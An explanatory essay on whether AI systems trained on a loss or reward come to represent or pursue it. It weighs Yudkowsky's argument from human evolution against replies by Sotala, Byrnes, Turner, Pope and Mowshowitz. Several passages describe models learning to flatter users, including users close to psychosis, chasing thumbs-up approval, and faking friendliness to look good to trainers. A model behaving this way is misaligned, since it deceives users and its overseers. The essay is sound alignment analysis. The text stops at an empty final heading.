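# Do trained minds represent their training signal? Genetic fitness, brain reward and AI training

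## The claim that trained systems do not carry their loss, and the case of human fitness

Training, in machine learning, is the automatic adjustment of a program's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend, disagree about whether a system trained hard enough on a score will end up wanting a high score, or wanting whatever the score measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such training does not ensure either result in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. His evidence is that natural selection shaped human beings by how well they passed on their genes, yet people mostly spend their days on other things. Critics reply that a brain learns from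 its own reward signal and never receives a score for reproduction, and that people do learn about that signal and sometimes chase it.

### Loss, reward and selection

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. The loss is a number that scores the output, and lower is better. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering it. It works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

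A simple model multiplies its input by a single parameter, w. The training example has input 2 and correct answer 10. If w starts at 3, the output is 6, and the loss (here the squared error) is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The output is now 7.6 and the loss 5.76. More steps bring w close to 5.

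After training, the model contains only the number 5. The training program computes the squared error and uses it to change w, but the finished model runs without it. Inspecting w wouldn't reveal which loss was used, because a different loss, such as the absolute error, would also have pushed w towards 5. The toy model shows that a number can change a system without being stored in it. It doesn't show whether a network with billions of parameters, which can store much more, also contains a description of how its trainers score it.

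In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that follows an action and makes the behaviour before it more or less likely. In natural selection, heritable variants become more common when their carriers leave more offspring than others do, without any training program or step size. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), gives the example of moths in a polluted city. If 1% of a light moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the light variant has a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for dark colouring that raises survival to 1.33% has a fitness of about 4. This difference compounds, so if two variants with fitnesses of 3 and 4 each start at half the population, the fitter one makes up almost 90% of it seven generations later.

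Loss, reward and reproductive success differ in nearly every detail of how they work, but each determines how a learner or a population changes. "Training signal" here means anything that does this.

### The argument of item 16

In item 16 of his list, Yudkowsky denies that training on an exact loss function thereby creates "an explicit internal representation of the loss function" which the AI then goes on pursuing in changed surroundings. Set out as an argument, the item runs roughly like this:

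1. Natural selection optimised the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an exact and simple criterion.
2. Humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Human evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of optimisation produced a general intelligence.
4. There are theoretical reasons to expect the same again: a search with limited resources first comes upon solutions that score well without aiming at the score.
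5. So training an AI hard on an exact loss does not by itself yield an AI that represents that loss and keeps pursuing it in new conditions.

The strength of the conclusion depends a good deal on the word "thereby". Read strictly, the conclusion only denies a guarantee, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to support it because one counterexample defeats a guarantee. This reading is also enough for Yudkowsky to dismiss any proposal that assumes an AI trained on a loss built from some simple concept will be perfectly aligned with that concept. (He separately objects that reward is not a reliable measure of alignment.) But he also expects the failure to happen again, and that forecast needs premises 3 and 4, of which premise 3 rests on a single case.

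The conclusion also combines two denials. It denies that training puts a representation of the loss in the system, and it denies that the system keeps pursuing the loss when conditions no longer resemble those of training (distribution shift). Pursuing the loss requires representing it in some way, since a system can hardly choose its actions for their effect on a quantity it has no information about. But an AI could represent its loss accurately and do nothing with it. Premise 2 is about what humans pursue, so it supports the second denial but leaves the first open.

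Suppose a newspaper editor renews the columnists whose pieces draw many readers and drops the rest. Readership then shapes what appears in the paper, even if no columnist has ever heard of the figures. One columnist may work out how the editor chooses and predict quite well which pieces will do badly, but still write about whatever she thinks important. She models the signal. A colleague who picks his subjects because he expects them to draw readers pursues it. On an ordinary day their columns might look the same, but a change in circumstances could reveal the difference. For instance, if an easy trick appeared that raised the reader count without anyone reading anything, only the colleague would have a reason to use it. The test is the same whether he wants readers for their own sake or only to keep his job.

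### What inclusive fitness is

The quantity in premise 1 is more complicated than a count of children. An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them. William Hamilton analysed this in 1964, work that *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay comparing genes and brains with people and AI systems, places among the beginnings of the gene-centred view of evolution. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping will spread:

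r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have r = 1/2, and first cousins have r = 1/8.

Suppose a bird could raise four chicks alone. If it spends part of the season feeding its sister's brood, it raises three, and its sister raises three more. Relatedness times benefit, r × B, is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick the helper gives up, so the inclination to help spreads. The helper's inclusive fitness is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for a bird that raises only its own chicks. If the recipient were a cousin, the benefit would be only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene for helping would become less common.

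Even r is easy to misread. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that sharing 95% of human genes does not make a chimpanzee a closer relative than a sister. r measures shared variation within a breeding population, so if a gene variant sets a person apart from others, that person's sister has a one-half chance of having it too.

### Why no ancestral brain could aim at it

No human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and the idea of natural selection is less than two hundred years old. Yudkowsky adds that the concept of fitness would have been of little use by itself. An agent trying to maximise its fitness would also need to know what causes reproductive success, including reciprocal altruism and costly signalling, which biologists worked out only in the last century. Without that knowledge, it would do worse than an animal with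 good instincts.

He thinks such a creature is possible. A being that cared only for reproduction, and knew that starving people have no children, would eat without any separate appetite for food. But he argues that animals had to eat, mate and avoid predators for millions of years before any brain could connect a fatty meal in autumn with a birth the following summer. In the meantime, selection could build brains in which nearby events, such as the taste of fat, acted as rewards. These events correlated with behaviour over short periods and with reproduction over long ones, so a simple learner could use them. When hominids began to plan, they used planning to pursue the rewards already in place. That took a small modification, whereas converting the whole motivational system to a single goal would have meant rebuilding it, and evolution cannot rewrite a whole design at once as a programmer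 can.

A commenter on Sotala's post adds that a dragonfly's brain is too small to hold the concept of fitness, and that a brain large enough would make the dragonfly's way of life impossible. The commenter suspects that for most of human evolution, a person who calculated fitness explicitly would have made too many mistakes, and that fixed answers worked better.

Ancestral people's inability to think about gene frequencies cannot fully explain why selection did not make them want fitness itself. They could certainly think about grandchildren, and an overriding desire to have as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have approximated fitness rather well, yet selection did not produce that desire either. Much of the explanation must therefore be that it was easier to build on existing drives.

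### Sugar, squirrels and contraception

Yudkowsky's usual example is the taste for sweet things. The title of his *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods they needed. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in that environment, and the liking persists although the calories do harm. Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud, a long series of ancestors who liked sugar and had children, from its present consequence, which may be that a person eats chocolate, gains weight and attracts fewer partners. The person today contains only the taste bud's physical form, a molecular sensor wired to reinforcement circuitry,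 and not the history that produced it.

The squirrel example appears in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Squirrels with a slight urge to bury nuts survived more winters, and over time the urge became innate. A squirrel can have this urge without knowing that winter is coming, or even that it can eat the nuts later. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of what they hid, apparently because they forgot where it was. An animal that stored food as part of a plan to reproduce would presumably store it somewhere easier to remember. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention beavers, which plug holes at the sound of running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent.

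Ignorance alone might explain the squirrel's behaviour, but it doesn't explain contraception. People who use condoms know how reproduction works, and they use that knowledge to keep the pleasure and avoid the pregnancy. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also emphasises the timing. On his rough chronology, human behaviour stayed in line with fitness for most of a 50,000-year expansion of human abilities, through the introduction of farming. Then technology, including contraception, arrived in a burst, and many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. An observer who checked at any earlier date would have found few signs of a problem.

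The three examples support different claims. Squirrels show that a signal can shape behaviour in a creature that has no model of it. The taste for sugar shows that a drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Contraception bears most directly on whether trained systems pursue their training signal, because only it involves creatures that understand that sex leads to reproduction and act to prevent it.

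### From human psychology to a forecast about AI

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky used the case of human fitness to explain why people value many things, including love, music, curiosity and chocolate, when evolution selected by a single criterion. He was glad of this outcome, since he thought a universe full of efficient replicators would be a waste. By 2022 he was using the case as evidence for a general rule about optimisation, and he had added a mechanism. Experience corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similarly corrects a goal that agrees with the training signal during training and departs from it elsewhere. He concludes that abilities will carry over to new conditions further than good aims do.

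Chapter 4 of the 2025 book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", presents the case to a general audience, and the supplement applies it to current systems. The supplement argues that gradient descent tends to strengthen whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, much as natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard long before it could have produced squirrels that plan. It suggests that language models acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter because trainers often reinforced them for flattering users, and that this impulse went badly wrong with users close to psychosis.

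A few lines later they write that AIs are in practice learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button, rather than what is good for those people. This is hard to reconcile with item 16, which predicts only an impulse to flatter. Such an impulse, like a squirrel's instinct, would persist even with no button present, whereas a system that aims at the thumbs-up is aiming at something very close to its training signal. Both systems would disappoint the people who built them, which may be why the supplement does not dwell on the difference.

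### People who know about fitness, and people who want children

The most obvious objections are to premise 2. One is that modern people can model fitness. Biologists write equations for it, and anyone who has read about Hamilton's rule has the concept. If item 16 meant that a product of selection can never represent the criterion that shaped it, the existence of evolutionary biology would refute that claim.

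In a passage that Sotala quotes, Soares says that early apes could not have reasoned from mating to fitness, and that their descendants do not start doing so "even though they now could". Instead, they invent condoms, and they resist anyone who tries to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. This supports the claim that a trained system need not pursue what it was trained for, since humans came to understand fitness without making it their goal. It gives less support to the claim that such a system does not represent its training signal. Selection did not give anyone the concept of fitness directly, but it did produce brains that eventually discovered the concept by studying the world, and an AI with enough knowledge might likewise find out how it was trained.

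In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares uses thought experiments to test what people really want. He asks whether you would let a module that reasoned more effectively about safety and food replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery. He also asks whether you would agree to die now so that something else could use your atoms to spread your particular genes as widely as possible. A fitness maximiser should accept both offers immediately. Soares's thought experiments don't measure what people would choose, but it is hard to imagine many people accepting the second offer.

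Children are the harder objection, because so many people want them for their own sake. Sotala argues that sex was never sufficient for reproduction, since a human infant dies without years of care, and that evolution accordingly gave people separate desires to have children and to look after them. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children, which leaves 78% who had them or wanted them. (That larger group must include some parents who had not wished to be parents, so it overstates the desire a little.)

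Sotala also denies that contraception marks the break that Yudkowsky describes, because people have always limited their families. He cites reports in *The Anthropology of Childhood* of infanticide among South American foragers, where it killed about one-fifth of children among the Ache of Paraguay and followed 54 of 141 births in one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers have small families because children are a burden on the move, while farmers have large ones because they can put children to work. He argues that evolution gave people several desires and a complicated way of weighing them against circumstances, and that modern people still use it.

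Soares answers the point about parental love by asking readers whether they care that their children have genomes. Most parents would presumably still love their children if the children moved to silicon bodies, even though the gene copies would be lost. What parents love and what selection rewarded overlapped almost completely in the past, but they separate once technology offers the choice. A commenter on Sotala's post also replies that old desires persist but now lead to fewer and fewer children. Sotala grants that birth rates below replacement could count as a large shift, but he gives this less weight because the decline is recent and most individuals still want children.

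The case seems to me to favour Yudkowsky and Soares on premise 2. The evidence about children shows that selection produced a desire close to its criterion, fitness, but that is still not a desire for fitness. But how close it is matters a great deal for the forecast. If training on human welfare produced an AI that cared about people as steadily as most parents care about their children, many would call that a success. Soares expects it to go wrong anyway, because he thinks small mismatches grow when a powerful system pushes its aims to extremes.

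*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes a related argument based only on results. It argues that intelligence enormously increased human success by evolution's measure, and that if alignment failed often, there should be traces of earlier intelligent species that died out. The size of the human population is fair evidence against the claim that the divergence between human goals and genetic fitness has already been a disaster for human genes. It does not show that anyone was trying to spread their genes, because a population can grow for a long time on drives that merely happen to produce children.

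### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's main objection is to premise 1. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait is what selection selects for. He imagines someone breeding 100 moths for lightness. The light variant of a gene begins at 60%: 36 moths carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the 36 breed, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light variant therefore has a fitness of 45 new copies per original copy, and the dark one 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures were calculated from the results. Whatever trait he had selected for, the variants that produced it would have had the higher fitness.

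The same equations describe selection by birds and selection by a breeder, except that the trait birds favour keeps changing. In England, selection favoured light moths before the factories came, dark moths while soot covered the cities, and light moths again when the air cleared. Selection in bacteria can go through a cycle. Bacteria first gain by producing a toxin and its antidote. Once every survivor is immune, they gain by dropping the toxin, and then by dropping the antidote, until the toxin becomes useful again. Selection can even lower average fitness. When a few bushes grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and prosper, but a forest in which every plant has a trunk bears less fruit than the bushes did. Sotala contrasts these cases with an image classifier, whose trainers keep the criterion fixed. He thinks that if the analogy between evolution and AI training holds at all, training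 an AI for one constant purpose resembles selecting humans to care about their offspring, which worked fairly well.

Work in the philosophy of biology supports some of this. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

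The commenter beneath Sotala's post gives the best answer. When a breeder prefers light moths, that preference is the reason they survive. In a sooty city, no preference for colour comes first, and dark moths become common because they survive and reproduce better there. The favoured colour changes with circumstances, but its link to reproduction holds, so reproduction is the better candidate for the target. Training can work similarly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might at first win with a tactic that works only on weak opponents and later lose with it, although winning earns the reward throughout. Sotala replies that AlphaGo's rewards always pushed directly towards winning positions, whereas evolution gave humans a mixture of motives, some aimed at offspring and others only loosely connected with them.

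Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but he does not find this reassuring, because an AI might just as easily decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as a target.

In the discussion, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, which is that a drive does what it does regardless of how or why it arose, so nobody should assume that an AI trained towards a goal in one setting will keep to that goal in another. He rejects the strong version, which is that the human record gives good reason to expect an AI to depart from its goal beyond recognition. His objection doesn't affect Item 16 read strictly, which needs only the weak version, but it does weaken the forecast. If selection acted on a liking for sweetness, a sex drive and an attachment to children, the human case looks more like training that succeeded in installing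 what it directly favoured, because people still have all three. On this view, inclusive fitness is a sum that biologists compute over many lives, and no brain ever received it as a learning signal.

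## The reply that evolution shaped reward circuitry and brains learned from it

A brain does receive reward. When a child first tastes honey, circuits that her genes built respond to the sugar, and their response strengthens the tendency to do whatever she did just beforehand, so she goes looking for honey again. Several alignment researchers think this undermines the argument from human fitness. A lifetime of learning lies between natural selection and anything a person wants, and they hold that AI training resembles that learning far more than it resembles selection.

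### Two steps from fitness to what people want

Members of each generation learn throughout their lives, and when they die, nearly everything they learned disappears except what they taught to others. Selection makes one small change per generation, and only to the frequencies of gene variants.

Genes in turn guide how a brain grows, influencing which regions connect, how experience strengthens or weakens the connections between neurons, and which events count as rewarding. From then on the brain changes many times a second in response to what happens to it, and selection has no further part in what that person learns. If a man has a vasectomy at thirty, he knows that his expected number of children has fallen sharply, just as he knows other facts about himself, but no separate signal in his brain registers the change.

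A toy calculation separates the role of genes from the role of learning. Suppose a person's liking for a food is a number between 0 and 1, and each serving moves it one-fifth of the way towards the reward that the food produces. Ice cream produces a reward of 1, and the liking starts at 0. After one serving it is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after three it is 0.488. Genes set the size of the reward and the one-fifth step. The calculation doesn't use the person's number of children, so a childless woman and a mother of six who eat the same ice cream end up liking it equally. Selection could change the result only by changing the genes that set those two numbers, and only in people not yet born.

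Fitness is therefore two steps removed from what people want. Selection shaped the reward circuitry, and each brain then formed its wants under the influence of reward. The reply treats brain reward as the counterpart of an AI's loss, because reward changes a brain's connections much as a loss changes an AI's parameters while the AI learns. Item 16's claim about losses then becomes a claim about how wants form under reward. People's indifference to fitness isn't direct evidence about that claim, since the whole mismatch might have arisen when selection shaped the circuitry. If selection had built circuits that rewarded sex and sweetness, and brains had come to want exactly those rewards, people would still use contraception, even though training had installed its signal perfectly in each brain.

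### Byrnes, Turner and Pope

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, compares a person with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. In his "genome = code" table, the genome corresponds to the code programmers wrote to build and train the player, lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained player. Evolution is not in the table because the engineers who wrote the code take its place. Byrnes says the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a learning algorithm that takes in sensations and rewards, builds a model of the world and chooses actions that tend to bring high reward. A separate part of the brain calculates the rewards.

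Byrnes made this comparison to predict how people will build artificial general intelligence, which is a different question from the one in item 16. He was arguing against the expectation that an automated search will do most of the design work and produce an intelligent algorithm its makers don't understand, as evolution produced the brain. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have with every well-known learning algorithm so far. He also expects that giving the resulting system the right goals will be very difficult, however people build it. The table is therefore no reason for optimism, though it does suggest where to look for evidence.

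Alex Turner answered item 16 in January 2023. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which holds that human values are many separate tendencies, each active in certain situations, that grow out of crude innate reward circuitry. He objects mainly to Yudkowsky's statement that evolution is the only known case. He argues that every human life is another case of a learning process producing values, and that there have been billions of these cases under slightly different conditions. Brains and AI systems also both learn by many small local changes, through a mixture of reinforcement learning and predicting incoming data. Turner grants that brains differ from AI systems in many ways, but he thinks evolution differs from AI training even more in nearly all of them.

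Turner doesn't conclude from this that people pursue reward. He thinks human values have departed from the reward system that shaped them and, more generally, that reward shapes an agent without usually becoming its goal. So his answer replaces Yudkowsky's evidence but leaves much of the conclusion intact, and someone could accept all of it and still agree with a strict reading of item 16. The billions of human cases are also weaker evidence than billions of independent cases would be, because people share nearly the same reward circuitry and learning rules, and a quirk in either would show up in every life. But researchers can vary what happens to a person or an animal and observe what it comes to want, which nobody can do with human evolution.

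Pope gives a numerical version of this reply in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which is mainly about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable and the methods that kept them aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to how much faster human civilisation has advanced than biological evolution. Pope explains that speed by comparing how many changes learning and selection make. If a brain changes twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain goes through about 1.2 billion changes while selection makes one. Other animals' learning is lost when they die. If human culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, that is still equivalent to about 120,000 brain changes for every step of selection, so Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as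 biological evolution.

Nobody knows how to compare one change in a brain with one shift in gene frequencies, so the count is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also concerns the speed of learning, and a brain could change a billion times without representing the reward behind the changes. The count does support the claim that almost all the adjustment behind an adult's particular wants happened after birth, under signals that don't include the number of descendants.

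Yudkowsky treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as the new conditions in which the trained system goes wrong. Pope replies that no modern person trained in the ancestral environment, because each is a fresh copy of the learning system and has trained on modern experience from birth. On this account, the taste for ice cream needs no special explanation. Ice cream activates inherited circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt, so people who eat it are rewarded and come to want more.

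This reply explains the ice cream example well, but it also means that we can learn little from the usual examples about how a trained system behaves in new conditions. A closer human parallel would be someone who grew up as a forager and moved to a city at forty, with her habits already formed. Even she would keep learning after the move, whereas developers commonly fix a network's parameters before releasing it.

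### Why genes cannot attach reward to a learned concept

Selection never gave ancestral people an overriding desire for grandchildren, partly because building on existing drives was easier. Turner gives another reason, which would apply even if such a desire had been very useful.

Suppose an engineer wants an AI that values trees. She plans to read off from the AI's model of the world how many trees it believes there are, and to reward it for a high number. Before training, the network has no concept of a tree. After training it probably has one, but she cannot know beforehand where it will form or what pattern of activity will represent it, so she cannot write the read-out in advance. Turner argues that, for the same reason, no gene can specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family or status. People learn these concepts, in a cortex that he thinks starts out largely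 random.

Genes can link reward to the senses more easily, because sensory nerves grow in predictable places. They can wire a circuit to the cells that carry signals out of the retina, and the circuit can release reward when it detects something shaped like a cute face. Taste receptors allow an even simpler connection. On this account, selection had to work through triggers that a circuit can detect without using anything the brain has learned, which rules out thoughts about one's grandchildren. Inclusive fitness was even further out of reach, because no ancestral brain contained the concept for selection to reward. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when one can only choose the shape of the fuselage before take-off and doesn't know where the airport is.

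Rough figures on the size of the genome support this. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, compares about 25,000 genes with roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or 4 billion connections per gene. The commenter guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The genome evidently cannot specify each of an adult's wants separately, but these figures suggest it could specify a few elaborate detectors for whatever mattered most.

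One obvious objection to Turner's argument is that genes could wire a circuit to the concept of a person if that concept usually forms in about the same place relative to the visual areas. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas, so such a circuit would miss its target in them, yet they still care about other people. He first gave less than a 4% chance that genes have access to learned concepts of this sort, raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique that lets engineers steer what a network learns about a chosen subject into a chosen part of it. Brains might have some way of doing the same. A commenter on Pope's essay also thinks it plausible that genes encode a concept as high-level as "snake".

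An AI's trainers don't face this obstacle in the same form. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, so it can strengthen the link between a concept and an action without anyone knowing where in the network the concept is. Pope adds that AI systems will presumably have a concept of human values during training, whereas ancestral humans had no concept of fitness. But AI systems can also learn, from the same text, what a reward is and how developers grade AI systems. Ignorance, which kept ancestral humans from being motivated by fitness, would therefore not prevent a language model from having a description of its training signal.

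### Three ways to match evolution with training

Some people use selective breeding as an intermediate analogy. A reply to the 2025 book, posted on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI developers resemble breeders because they choose both the environment and the selection criterion. Over about ten thousand years, dogs developed a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves. They turned out fairly close to what their owners wanted. The human brain, by contrast, has fixed rewards that nobody chose to promote good conduct, and bullying or hurting people can be rewarding.

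Selective breeding can also produce unexpected results. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions an attempt to select insects for small populations, in which the insects evolved to eat larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist answers that a careful breeder could have predicted both results, which is probably true of the hens, at least in hindsight.

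| | Evolution as training | Evolution as the engineers' design work | Selective breeding as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it | Yudkowsky and Soares | Byrnes, Turner and Pope | A LessWrong reply to the 2025 book |
| Counterpart of the AI's developers | None | Natural selection | Breeders |
| Counterpart of the loss or reward | Inclusive genetic fitness | Brain reward, and errors in predicting sensations | The breeders' criterion |
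| What training changes | The genes of a population | The connections in one brain | The genes of a breed |
| Counterpart of the trained AI | The human species | An adult's knowledge, habits and values | Dogs |
| Evidence to look at | Whether people pursue fitness | What people come to want after particular rewards | Whether dogs behave as breeders hoped |

In dog breeding, a person sets the selection criterion, but a puppy still learns during its lifetime from its own innate rewards and never receives the breeder's criterion as a signal. Dogs therefore have the same gap between selection and learning that humans have, which matters when asking whether a learner comes to represent what trained it.

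If evolution corresponds to design work, fitness corresponds to the developers' intention. A designer who wanted early humans to have as many descendants as possible might give them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives that she hoped would lead them to reproduce, then leave them to learn. A hundred thousand years later, they would be using condoms, and her project would have failed. An AI company's project could fail in the same way, either because the reward it picked was a poor stand-in for what it wanted or because the AI learned to want something other than the reward. Human history would then be a warning that a trained mind may not do what its designer intended, but it would not show which of these two failures had occurred.

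Pope also rejects this use of evolution, because programmers choose a training method for reasons that have no parallel in natural selection. He is right that programmers can inspect a design, test it and change their minds before the next version, and evolution could do none of that deliberately. But the warning depends only on the possibility that a designer's chosen rewards will fail to produce what the designer wanted, and the reasons behind the choice hardly matter to that possibility.

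### Parameters as genes

Another objection is that a loss does not correspond to brain reward. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly, as selection adjusts gene frequencies, and both are outer processes that keep whatever produces better results. If parameters correspond to genes, then lifetime learning corresponds to what a language model learns within one conversation and loses when the conversation ends. Byrnes conceded in an update to his essay that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does in a sense learn this way, since later layers use what earlier layers have computed. He doubted that this would be enough for general intelligence.

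The objection has more force for models that reason at length before they answer. A commenter on Pope's essay suggests that a very long chain of reasoning on a hard problem comes close to the conditions under which Pope would expect evolution's pattern to return, because a great deal of thinking happens inside the model and the outer process acts only at the end. Another commenter replies that trainers can base their adjustments on the contents of the reasoning, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. A model also keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, while every baby starts again. The first difference matters less when trainers score only the final answer, but training still adjusts the parameters that did the reasoning, whereas selection does not adjust the brain of an animal that dies.

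In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), CuriousApe11 asked LessWrong why people compare gradient descent with selection at all. Charlie Steiner answered that the best comparison may depend on the system. If future AIs do much of their learning inside a process that training has shaped, evolution could become the better comparison. That seems right, and it means no single set of correspondences will fit every AI.

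Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, they stress how little information selection can pass on. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which gives a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent recalculates the effect of billions or trillions of parameters with each new batch of text. They say it can learn more from a thousand batches than selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations.

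They argue that this difference is a reason for more pessimism. Ancestral humans did better if they looked like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simpler solution was to make people who really were friendly. A large network has room for a great many conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without being friendly. In their view, evolution and AI training both still blindly adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour meets a requirement.

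Their point about capacity complicates item 16. If the genome's small size explains why humans got general drives that take little information to encode, it may also help explain why they got no representation of fitness. A network that can store a vast number of patterns can also store a description of its own training. This doesn't mean the description will form, but it makes the human case weaker evidence that it won't.

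*The Standard Analogy* contains a similar argument from the optimist, who treats fitness as an extremely sparse reward. Selection determines which gene variants spread but doesn't score individual acts, so many different sets of drives could have produced high fitness. AI trainers can supply a correct output for each of billions of inputs, which leaves far fewer ways to fit the data. The pessimist answers that a system trained to look good to its trainers will look good to them, whatever is going on inside it. Dense scoring constrains behaviour on the examples, but two systems that behave identically on all of them could still differ in whether they represent the scoring.

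### How much a brain learns

The reply depends on the view that a brain learns most of its desires during life. Answering CuriousApe11, Byrnes contrasts this view with a school of thought that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in that school. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school, and that this partly explains their disagreement with him.

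Yudkowsky has estimated that 7.5 megabytes of the genome, a hundredth of the whole, specify brain wiring. On the two-level view, those megabytes would contain rules for learning, a layout of regions, a list of rewards and some reflexes, which is roughly what programmers write before a training run. A nativist would expect them to contain much of the finished mind, including specific motives such as jealousy or disgust. If nativists are right, selection shaped adult motives fairly directly, which strengthens the comparison between selection and training.

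Finding that values are heritable wouldn't show whether they are innate or learned from reward, since a gene that makes a brain respond more strongly to company could make sociability run in families without specifying that friendship is valuable. Innate behaviour in other species is better evidence for nativism. A squirrel's urge to bury nuts suggests that genes can produce a fairly specific motive in an animal that doesn't understand its purpose. But even a brain whose values were all innate would receive no signal about its fitness. Nativism instead challenges the claim that brains learn nearly all their values from reward.

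### Mowshowitz's answer to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, published *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* in 2023. Pope had argued that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose objective omits human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Mowshowitz thinks most of these conditions are unnecessary. He argues that an inner learner is just as dangerous if it arises by accident, sees no reason why the ratio must be in the billions, and thinks supervision may fail anyway. Reproduction acts as partial supervision of culture, since celibate religious orders cannot grow by having children, but this hasn't made culture serve reproduction.

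Pope replied beneath the post that the list described only what would reproduce the same mechanism, and that he had never claimed this mechanism was the only cause of misalignment. The two then discussed how close a parallel must be to count as evidence, which Mowshowitz took to be their real disagreement.

Pope made his argument in terms of probability. He was discussing the sudden rise in human abilities, but the same reasoning applies to fitness. Let G be the hypothesis that trained systems generally fail to pursue their training signal, and suppose someone starts out 50% confident in G. If G is true, the chance that humans would turn out indifferent to fitness is, say, 99.9%. If the person thinks the chance is 10% when G is false, learning how humans turned out should raise their confidence in G to about 91%. Pope thinks the outcome was nearly certain even if G is false, because the two-level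 structure meant that brains trained on something other than fitness. If that chance is 98%, the person's confidence should rise only to 50.5%.

Mowshowitz argues that if humans had turned out to be conscious and determined maximisers of their genetic fitness, people would surely have become more hopeful about AI, so the fact that humans are not must be at least some reason for pessimism. He is right as a matter of logic, and Pope's "no evidence" is too strong if taken literally. But the evidence can be very weak. If almost nobody who understood how brains learn would have expected humans to maximise fitness, finding that they don't should barely change anyone's view of AI. Pope replied that a world in which humans did maximise fitness would break nearly all of his models.

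Mowshowitz also uses Pope's idea of fresh training runs against him. He argues that if each new human's values depend on the details of their experience, each new AI's values will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. Pope found this baffling, because he can't see where else an AI's values would come from. His answer doesn't remove the practical worry, but it makes it a worry about the particular data and rewards that developers choose, which they can study without looking at human evolution.

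### Whether the learner can observe its signal

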